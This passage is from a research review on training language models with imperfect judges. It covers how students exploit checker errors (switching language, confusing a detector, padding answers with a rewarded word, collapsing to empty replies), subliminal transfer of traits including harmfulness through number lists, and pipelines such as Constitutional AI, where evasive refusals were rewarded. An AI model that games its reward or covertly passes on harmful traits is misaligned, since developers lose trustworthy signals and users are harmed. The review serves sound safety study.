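Random errors did little harm to Qwen but lowered OLMo's final score by up to 13.5 points. *J* is 0.5 in both random rows, so it doesn't explain why false rejections hurt OLMo more than false acceptances did. In Rad and colleagues' own runs on programming tasks, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, false acceptances did more harm. At *J* = 0.3, students scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The same runs confirmed that students learn nothing at *J* = 0 and get worse when *J* is negative. So *J* predicted the direction of learning in these runs, but not the final score after a limited amount of training.

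Systematic false rejections were mostly harmless because the student could avoid them by changing the format of its answers. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

Systematic false acceptances did the most damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the full reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and progress stopped. Rewarding the harmless word had a similar effect, because the students added it to solutions that were otherwise mostly sound. When the students used the other word, they also tended to make up results instead of calculating them. Rewarding that word reinforced the habit, and the students lost the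 skill they had started with.

Egashira and colleagues predict which of these outcomes will occur from what they call the conditional advantage of a feature. This is the average advantage, under a perfect judge, of the responses that have the feature:

*C* = average of *A*\* over responses with the feature,

where *A*\* is a response's advantage according to the true answers. A positive *C* means that responses with the feature are better than average.

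They tested 51 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they trained one OLMo student with a checker that accepted any response containing it. Common phrases with a negative *C* led to collapse, while phrases with a positive *C* usually stopped progress early. Rare phrases with a negative *C* tended to disappear. For example, one phrase with *C* = −0.13 initially appeared in 12.8% of responses, and its student ended with 2% accuracy. Another with *C* = −0.14 initially appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and its student reached 89%.

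The rewards may explain why the starting frequency matters. A response with an accepted phrase always earns 1, while other responses earn the student's accuracy on average. The phrase therefore adds 0.8 to the expected reward of a student that is right 20% of the time, but only 0.1 at 90% accuracy. If the phrase is rare at first, honest answers may earn almost as much before it spreads. The same reasoning fits a test in which the checker accepted the harmful word only half the time. The students in that test learned to calculate, which earns more than relying on the word once a student gets more than half the sums right.

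A judge's error rate before training can mislead a developer. When the checker accepted approximate answers only on one side of the true value, it made fewer errors at the start, but the students did worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided rewards probably pushed the students to overestimate or underestimate.

The same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But these experiments used artificial rules on one arithmetic task, and a real judge may have several weaknesses that depend on the question as well as the response.

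### Judges of different accuracy

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also replaced MBPP's tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. They measured the student's actual performance by running the tests.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual tests | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 30B judge | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 4B judge | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 |
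| *Before training* | 3 | 0.487 | |

With the 4B judge, the student's true score peaked at step 39 and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. This is consistent with the student learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, but Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye note that the two curves come from different exercises and don't identify a mechanism. The size of the gap is also uncertain because there was one run per judge.

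Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results. The 4B judge had lower precision, but precision also depends on the student, since the same judge becomes more precise as wrong answers become rarer. A fair comparison would test both judges on the same programs.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended tasks, using a different reward model in each of three runs. The reward models, which score responses, predicted human preferences with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained with the 85% reward model won only 4 percentage points more comparisons than it lost against the model trained with the 75% one, but 25 points more against the model trained with the 65% one. Human evaluators reached similar conclusions.

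The 65% model was less accurate, and it also separated good answers from bad ones less clearly. It gave most responses scores near the middle of its scale, with a variance of 0.067 compared with 0.194 for the best model. Because the experiment did not isolate either effect, the drop between 75% and 65% does not prove that there is a threshold.

### Rubric judges in medicine, law and finance

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested judges on professional questions that have no single right answer. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and PRBench contains legal and financial questions. Each task has a rubric whose criteria carry positive or negative weights. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and on HealthBench the reward is

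sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all positive weights.

If the positive weights add up to 10, and a response earns 8 of those points but makes an error weighted −2, its reward is 0.6. PRBench uses a similar formula with a minimum of zero.

The researchers screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 for training. They used these judges to train Qwen3 students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and also trained the 8B student on PRBench. They measured the judges' agreement with reference verdicts from three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which also graded the trained students. The table gives results for some of the judges on the hard HealthBench tasks.

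| Judge used in training | F1 with reference verdicts | 8B student | 4B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
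| *No training* | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Agreement with the references didn't reliably identify the best judge. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1, yet one produced the joint best 8B student and the other the worst. GPT-oss 20B agreed with the references much more than Qwen3 Next 80B did, but their 8B students scored about the same.

However, the link between a judge's F1 and its students' scores is weak mainly because of one judge, Qwen3 8B. On the hard tasks, the correlation between F1 and the 8B students' published scores is about 0.8 across the other eleven judges, but about 0.3 when Qwen3 8B is included. Plesner and colleagues could not explain why that judge failed. Their own analysis excluded it and covered all the tasks and student sizes. In that analysis, a judge's accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge. A developer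 can therefore use agreement to rule out very poor judges, but a judge that scores well on agreement may still fail as Qwen3 8B did.

On a mixed set that gave more weight to ordinary medical questions, 12 of the 31 HealthBench runs left the student worse than before training, compared with 5 of 31 on the hard tasks alone. With the Qwen3 8B judge, students of all three sizes again scored lower than before training. So did the 4B students trained with three other judges and the 1.7B students trained with six others.

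For example, the 1.7B student of GPT-oss 20B improved from 0.08 to 0.21 on the hard tasks but fell from 0.29 to 0.26 on the mixed set. Given how the mixed set is weighted, its score on ordinary questions must have fallen from about 0.42 to 0.29. This drop is hard to explain, because the students had trained only on ordinary questions.

The clearest collapse occurred under the weakest judge, LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were almost uncorrelated with the reference verdicts. The 1.7B student's average response shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

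On PRBench, every student beat the untrained model. Scores on the full finance set rose from 0.23 to between 0.34 and 0.46, and on the legal set from 0.30 to between 0.37 and 0.43. But responses grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the limit of 5,000, and by the end of training 35% to 96% of answers, depending on the student, reached the limit. The 96% figure comes from the finance student trained with GPT-oss 120B as its judge. Unfinished answers may partly explain why this student scored only 0.38 although its judge agreed well with the references.

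Most of the evidence for using a cheap judge comes from Gemma 4 26B. The 8B students trained with it scored on average only 0.01 below the best student in each comparison, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference models. On a sample of medical tasks, grading cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the researchers picked this judge after seeing the students' results. They also never trained a student with one of the expensive reference models, so the experiment cannot show how much worse a student does with the cheaper judge.

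All the final scores come from language models. The three graders gave the same verdict on 81.5% of criteria in a sample of medical answers, but they may share errors, which averaging their scores would not remove. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no mistakes, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The paper has no controlled repeats of its training runs, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

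### Can error structure explain the conflict?

Some papers conclude that an imperfect judge is good enough, while others call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that these papers mostly studied different kinds of error. Random errors slow learning. False acceptances can stop or reverse it if the student can learn to trigger them. Systematic errors that the student cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or do little harm.

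Egashira and colleagues provide the best support for this explanation because they varied the errors while keeping the task, students and training method the same. When the errors were systematic, students could lose nearly all their accuracy even if the checker made few mistakes at the start.

The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B fits the theory poorly, because the errors were random and *J* was well above zero. The model's weak reasoning may explain the collapse, but then the outcome depends on the model being trained as well as on the errors. OLMo's lower final scores under random noise conflict less with the theory, which predicts full recovery only with unlimited training.

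Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, with some of the correct answers replaced by strings that the model was very unlikely to write. The average score over six mathematics tests fell from 44.5 with 10% of the answers replaced to 38.7 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%. The untrained model scored 24.8. The replacements would almost never reward a wrong answer, so they should only have reduced the number of useful problems. Training on just the 400 problems that kept their correct answers in the 50% run would show whether the loss of data explains the fall.

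Wrong labels that the student can reproduce don't always cause a collapse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the wrong labels were the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. One reason may be that a wrong answer earns reward on only one problem, while a phrase that the judge accepts earns it on every problem.

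In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi also found systematic false acceptances that did little harm. The lenient tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.20.

These cases show that knowing an error is systematic is not enough to predict its effect on the student. Whether the student can exploit the error is a better guide, but researchers often learn this only after the student has done so, which makes the explanation hard to disprove. Conditional advantage avoids this problem because researchers can measure it before training, but they need true answers for a sample of the student's responses and a guess about which feature the judge wrongly rewards.

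### Judge accuracy during training

A stronger student's mistakes can be harder to detect, and a student may also learn to write answers that its judge overrates. In Gupta and Joshi's medical training runs with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the students did not meet grew from 39% to 65% as their rubric scores improved. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend.

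The strong judge solved only part of the problem. When other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. A rubric can omit things that matter, and a more accurate judge will still reward only what the rubric lists.

Judges sometimes accept empty or worthless answers. These errors may barely affect the judge's accuracy on an ordinary test set, where such answers are rare, but a student that produces one during training can learn to repeat it. Gupta and Joshi report training runs that collapsed in this way.

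Other judges seem more stable. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model judged a student's reasoning in mathematics, and its verdicts matched those of an automatic checker about 85% to 90% of the time during training. Some disagreement was intended, since the teacher could reject faulty reasoning that led to a right answer. But steady agreement is only weak evidence that a judge is stable, because agreement also depends on how often the student is right. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the true answers 50% of the time when the student is right on half the problems, and 90% of the time when it is right on 90% of them. Measuring false-positive and false-negative rates separately on the student's current answers would show whether the judge itself had changed.

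### Remedies

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, train the student only on rejections, which were much more reliable than acceptances in their tests. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B look for errors in their own solutions to olympiad problems. The solutions were wrong 96% to 97% of the time when the models reported an error, and 44% to 46% of the time when they found none.

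Their method lowers the probability of each rejected response and never directly raises that of an accepted one. The loss for a rejected response is

(2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β),

where π is the student's current probability of writing the response, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original student, and β is a constant. As π falls below π₀, the loss flattens, so the student doesn't keep moving away from an answer it has already mostly abandoned.

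The method also weights the loss by the share of responses in the group that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts six of eight responses, the weight is 0.75. If it rejects all eight, the weight is zero, because lowering the probability of every response does not show the student what to write instead.

Xu and colleagues measured how often at least one of 16 attempts solved a problem. The table compares the olympiad problems with CodeContests, a programming benchmark where a small set of public tests served as the judge.

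| Task and student | Before training | GRPO | Rejections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 4B | 41.18 | 43.75 | 50.47 |
| CodeContests, 8B | 43.10 | 49.58 | 55.04 |
| Olympiad problems, 4B | 73.78 | 74.44 | 75.33 |
| Olympiad problems, 8B | 74.37 | 76.97 | 76.52 |

Learning only from rejections worked well with program tests but hardly helped with the language-model judge, and GRPO did slightly better for the 8B student. The judge found only 9% to 13% of the wrong olympiad solutions, while the public tests found 91% of the wrong programs. The published rates imply that the judge rejected only about 4% to 6% of all solutions before training, which left the student with little to learn from.

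Yang and colleagues correct suspect labels during training. Their method replaces a label with the student's most common answer if that answer has been gaining votes and was also the most common in earlier rounds. When half the labels were replaced by strings the student would not write, the method raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9, about the same as the score with only 10% of the labels replaced. When the wrong labels were answers the student wrote, the average gain over all noise rates was 3.9 points. The method relies on the student's most common answer being right, so it can reinforce a mistake the student makes consistently.

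A developer who knows a judge's two error rates can also adjust the training signal for them. Gupta and Joshi report gains from such corrections when errors depend only on whether the response is right. One such correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

Occasional use of a perfect checker works against a wider range of errors. Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step and the faulty checker on the others. This restored most of the lost progress when the students had only stopped improving, but they had to use the perfect checker on every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases the students kept the wrongly rewarded feature but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so only the perfect one affected training.

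## Experiments on traits passed from guide to student without visible content

A developer who rechecks a guide's labels can find at least some of the mistakes that a student would copy. But a guide can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers.

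### Number lists from a guide that prefers owls

The experiment has four steps.

1. The researchers take a base model and give it a trait, either through a prompt or through fine-tuning. This model is the guide.
2. The guide writes responses on an unrelated subject, for example by continuing a list of numbers.
3. A filter discards every response that breaks a strict format or refers to the trait.
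4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining responses, without the prompt, and ask it about its favourite animal.

With GPT-4.1 models, the student named the guide's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose guide had no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The control matters because fine-tuning on any numbers might change how a model answers questions about animals.

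Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the guide wrote code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning, and with more worrying traits. In one test, a guide that tended to give harmful answers wrote the numbers, and the student began to give harmful answers too, even though the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on such a guide's mathematical reasoning also became harmful, although the researchers had kept only correct and harmless examples. This case is closest to ordinary practice, since developers often train students on a guide's reasoning.

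Cloud and colleagues searched the data for hints the filter might have missed, both by hand and with language models, and neither method reliably found the trait. Changing the student gave better evidence that missed hints don't explain the effect. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano guide affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5, although hints with a general meaning should have affected both. The trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

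The effect is also uneven. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* counts successes for only 7 of 18 animals in one set of Cloud and colleagues' results.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues prove that if guide and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any output of the guide moves the student towards the guide. The reason is easiest to see with squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + δ the guide's, with δ small. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about *J*δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A gradient step towards the guide's output changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The product of this change with δ is proportional to

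δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*δ = |*J*δ|²,

which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the guide or, at worst, sideways, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. If the two models start from different parameters, *J*δ no longer describes the difference between their outputs and the argument fails.

The theorem does not predict how strong a trait will be after thousands of steps. It also does not directly cover a guide whose trait comes only from a prompt, since that guide has the same parameters as the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes this case as training a model to behave as if it had received the guide's prompt. The student can match the numbers better by behaving this way, which also changes its answers about animals.

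*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, states the condition more broadly. According to its abstract, the effect requires the same base model or a "behaviourally matched" one.

Even that may be too narrow. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small Pythia models, some of which differ only in their initial parameters or the order of their pretraining data. They counted the students that gave the guide's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

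| Guide and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four counts were far above chance, so transfer did not require a shared starting point, but it was usually tiny without one. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

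The signal in the numbers can be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the guide's lists with lists of random numbers, matching only how often the guide had begun a list with each number. These random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. So in Pythia, much of the trait passed to the student through a slight excess of certain numbers.

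### When a judge only chooses between the student's responses

A judge seems to have much less opportunity to pass on a trait than a guide that writes the training data. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The student, which had no special preference, wrote five continuations of each number list. The judge, which was told in its prompt that it loved a particular animal, only chose among them.

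The judge did not write a verdict. The researchers computed the probability it assigned to each continuation under two prompts, and scored the continuation by

log *p*(continuation | animal prompt) − log *p*(continuation | neutral prompt).

Suppose one continuation has a log-probability of −40.0 with the cat prompt and −40.5 with the neutral one, while another has −38.2 and −38.0. Their scores are 0.5 and −0.2, so the judge picks the first continuation, although the second is more probable under both prompts. Subtracting the neutral log-probability removes nearly everything that makes a list look good to an ordinary judge and leaves the effect of the animal prompt.

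For each list, the highest-scoring continuation became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. One student trained on these pairs with DPO, and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A control student trained on pairs from a judge with only the neutral prompt. If the labels carry the judge's preference, the first two students should move in opposite directions from the control. The researchers measured the probability each student gave each animal in 50 versions of a multiple-choice question.

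| Judge's animal | Normal labels against control | Swapped labels against control | Questions on which the normal student favoured the animal more than the swapped one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 52% |

The paper does not give a unit for the shifts, which are probably percentage points. For cats and lions, the swapped labels are good evidence that the direction of the choice matters, because the two students trained on identical text. Pandas showed almost no effect, and Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the result depends on how strongly the judge already preferred the animal. They chose these three animals because the judge measurably preferred them, so a random selection might have given weaker results.

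The published error ranges reflect only the number of questions, not differences between training runs, which could be large. A second round of training, in which the students wrote new lists for the judge, also gave mixed results. The gap between normal and swapped students grew for all three animals when the students were trained to imitate the chosen responses, but shrank for all three when they were trained with DPO.

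In ordinary use, a judge writes its choice, and no one subtracts a neutral judge's score from its own. Magistrali and colleagues came closer to this by asking the judge which of two lists better matched its inner preferences. When the bias came only from the prompt, the student trained on normal labels favoured the target animal more than the one trained on swapped labels on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The labels seem to have pushed the students the wrong way, if they had any effect. When the judge had been fine-tuned to have the preference and also received the animal prompt, the figure rose to 84% for lions but was only 2% for cats. The main result therefore shows that preference labels can carry a hidden trait, but not that they usually do when a judge answers in words.

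### When a judge only gives rewards

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested the same idea with GRPO. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers for each prompt and trained only on their own lists. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that had been given a favourite animal through a prompt or fine-tuning. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to each list, without subtracting a neutral judge's score.

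Most of such a reward has nothing to do with the animal, because any copy of the model assigns a high probability to typical lists. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs that started from the same parameters and used the same prompts. In one pair, for example, one judge preferred sloths and the other preferred lemurs. Let *B* be the student's average log-probability for "sloth" minus that for "lemur" across 40 questions. The effect of the judge's trait is

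*S* = ½(change in *B* under the sloth judge − change in *B* under the lemur judge).

In one setting, *B* rose by 0.050 under the sloth judge and fell by 0.097 under the lemur judge, so *S* was about 0.073. Any change that both judges cause cancels out.

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail separately:

- **Emission:** judges with different animals score the same lists differently, by more than judges with the same animal do.
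- **Absorption:** the lists that a judge favours are ones whose reinforcement would also move the student towards the judge's animal.
- **Transfer:** these small pushes add up over 80 training steps.
- **Behaviour:** the change appears in the student's answers.

The stages follow from the arithmetic of a GRPO step. Let *d* be half the difference between the two judges' advantages for a list, and let *k* measure how much *B* rises when that list becomes more likely. The first step then changes *S* by an amount proportional to

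corr(*d*, *k*) × σ_*d* × σ_*k*,

where the σ terms are standard deviations. If the correlation is zero, the student does not move towards either judge's animal, however strongly the judges disagree.

Emission occurred in nearly every setting and had mundane causes. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and having the name in the prompt made them favour larger or smaller numbers. Replacing "love" with "hate" in the prompt mostly left the number preference in place, so the judge was passing on an association with a word as much as a liking for the animal.

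Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its trait, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 settings. They excluded two settings because the student broke the format too often. Their statistical test detected transfer in 17 settings at a false-discovery rate of 5%, and in one more at a looser threshold. It did not detect transfer in the other 28, which does not prove that transfer was absent.

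The effect was small. At *S* = 0.035, close to a typical value for the successful settings, the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differs between the two students by a factor of *e*^0.07, or about 1.07. A student originally equally likely to choose sloths or lemurs would choose sloths about 50.9% of the time under one judge and 49.1% under the other. Kim and Choi checked sampled answers in twelve settings. The animals that students named shifted in only two of them, and neither shift remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

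In two settings, the researchers replaced each judge's reward with the average of both judges' rewards. The students changed about as much overall, but the trait no longer passed to them. This makes it fairly clear that the trait had passed through the differences between the judges' rewards.

Kim and Choi also gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 training steps, the students' descriptions of their own manner had moved towards the judge's preference in four of twelve settings and away from it in two. Some changes also appeared in the students' answers, but the choices implied by the answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

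The researchers detected no transfer in any of the 46 settings where the judge came from the other model family. The average *S* was 0.002, with a 95% interval that included zero, compared with 0.016 when the student's own model was the judge. The judges from the other family had detectable preferences but favoured different lists, so their scores did not push the student in a consistent direction. Judges with eight billion parameters also produced no detectable transfer, even when they came from the student's own family. This is reassuring for developers who use a judge much larger than the student, although the researchers trained students with these larger judges in only eight of the settings.

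### The dispute about adapters

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a side effect of a cheap training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrix *W*₀ and learns a small addition to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*,

where α is a scaling constant and *r* is the rank, the shared dimension of the thin matrices *B* and *A*. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

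Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists at different ranks. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the guide's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 22.0 |

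The effect was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. The rank-64 owl student was trained with Qwen's default prompt, which gives the model's name. It named owls in 21.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only 1.0% with an empty prompt and 1.6% with one that called it ChatGPT. Switching the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

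The trait did not always pass to the student, even when training and testing used the same prompt. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, wolf students reached 97.9%, while owl students stayed near their starting level. This unpredictability makes the effect hard to exploit and hard to rule out, since a developer might test a student with the wrong prompt and miss the trait.

Other experiments contradict the claim that adapters are necessary. In a July 2026 reply titled *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Lawrence Feng reported the effect at every rank and with full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Nief and colleagues list only one learning rate, 0.0002, so their curve may partly show which ranks suit that rate. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, but this was not a direct repetition because they used plain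 stochastic gradient descent, while Nief and colleagues' standard optimiser was AdamW.

The training methods of the earlier studies do not settle the matter. As Nief and colleagues point out, Cloud and colleagues used rank-8 adapters for their open-weight models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Magistrali and colleagues do not say whether they used adapters, and Kim and Choi do not say in their main text. If either study used them, its results could also depend on the rank.

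The measurements are compatible because transfer can vanish under one set of training settings and appear under another. Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile, but "artifact" is too strong a word for it because it also occurs without adapters. Hu and colleagues strengthen this reading, since they produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it, either by adding extra tokens to the student's prompt or by training only the layer that turns tokens into vectors.

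### What filters miss, and how much it matters

A number list from a guide that prefers owls is a valid response, so it contains no error for an agreement filter to detect or relabelling to correct. The trait is a slight statistical bias that recurs across thousands of responses, so it does not average out as random errors do.

Some tests can detect the tilt even though a reader cannot see it. Hu and colleagues searched for a prompt that would make the number lists as probable as possible. Their method first learns a prompt made of arbitrary vectors, then has the model put it into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. The prompts that GPT-5.4-mini proposed after seeing examples and scores never named it. Because the method tests only the data, it can also reveal a trait that the student has not acquired.

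A student can change even when its output is harmless. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gave guides their traits by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations. Students always learned the vector from numbers the guides generated, but only some showed the trait in their answers.

Ordinary text may be a more serious channel for passing on traits than numbers. Hu and colleagues used an existing method to select real preference pairs that agreed with a hidden prompt. Training on these pairs made students flattering or harmful, even when the student was a different model from the one that selected the data. Because the pairs were chosen deliberately, the experiment is better evidence about sabotage than about accidents.

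The size of the accidental effect is uncertain. Most studies test for a favourite animal, and the two closest to judging use token probabilities in ways that many developers do not. Ordinary fine-tuning can also look like transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on data from a guide with no preference can shift a student's traits, and that a trait may rise and then fall during training. A single measurement at the end of training, without a control student, can therefore overestimate or underestimate transfer.

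The same paper proposes a defence that a developer can use without knowing the trait. It penalises the student for moving away from its base model, strongly at first and less as training continues. This greatly reduced transfer in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task. A developer can also choose a guide from another model family, which weakened or prevented transfer in most of the number experiments but did not stop it when the data was ordinary text.

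## Model-made labels in published training pipelines

Companies that train chatbots publish much less about their labelling guides than academic researchers do, but three pipelines have fairly detailed public records. Constitutional AI uses a language model to label responses for harmlessness, UltraFeedback is an open dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, and FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web text selected by a classifier trained on a language model's ratings. In each case, the language model labelled more than 180,000 items.

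### Harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to pay crowd workers to compare chatbot responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept the human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to compare responses for harmlessness. The only human guidance for those comparisons was 16 written principles and a few worked examples.

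1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. It then criticises its answer according to a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. It repeats this until there are four rewrites, and the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on them.
2. The fine-tuned model writes two new responses to each prompt. The guide, a pretrained model, receives both with a random principle and chooses the less harmful one. Its probabilities for the two options become the label.
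3. A preference model learns from these labels and the human helpfulness labels to give any response a score.
4. The fine-tuned model trains by reinforcement learning with that score as its reward.

In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", a language model labelled 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, one for each prompt meant to provoke a harmful response. Crowd workers wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model wrote the other 140,335. People labelled a further 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. A preference model trained on both sets then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

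The researchers first tested language models on 438 comparisons that the researchers had written and ranked. The results suggested that models somewhat larger than their 52-billion-parameter model would match a preference model trained on human labels. Crowd workers then compared 24 saved versions of the trained models, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They judged the models trained on a language model's harmlessness labels to be less harmful than those trained on human ones.

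However, this comparison probably favoured the guide. The crowd workers who made the older harmlessness labels had chosen the more harmless response, which was often a refusal to discuss the subject. Workers in the final test had instructions to prefer a response that explained its objections over an equally harmless evasion. By the new standard, the older human labels contained a systematic error, and Bai and colleagues think their preference model learned from it to reward evasiveness.

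Students trained too long on the guide's labels became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provoking prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

The researchers also limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. When the guide reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, and students trained without the limit learned to write more extreme responses. A preference model of this kind converts the gap *d* between two scores into a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), so a label of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6, while a label of 0.6, the highest allowed, requires a gap of 0.41. The limit reduces the reward that a student can gain from a wrong label, but it does not correct the label.

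Anthropic still trains its models with written principles, but its public descriptions are now much less specific. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the principles to criticise and revise its own responses during training. Neither source gives the number of model-made labels or the share that people check, and the detailed figures from 2022 describe a research model rather than a current product.

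### GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, producing 255,864 responses in total. GPT-4 first received all four responses to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Then, in a separate request for each response, it wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

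The pool contained strong and weak models from the same families, so that a family's style would not become a sign of quality. But it also contained GPT-4, the judge, so GPT-4 scored some of its own responses and could have favoured them.

To check GPT-4's judgments against human ones, three students compared 400 pairs of responses, choosing the better response or declaring a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student on 59.7% of pairs on average, about as often as the students agreed with each other (54.7% to 58.1%). Random choices would agree on 33%. However, only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains 340,025 pairs. The other 300 came from the test sets of three benchmarks.

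To use the dataset for DPO, developers have to reduce the four responses to a pair. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a version in which the preferred response is the one with the highest overall score and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three.

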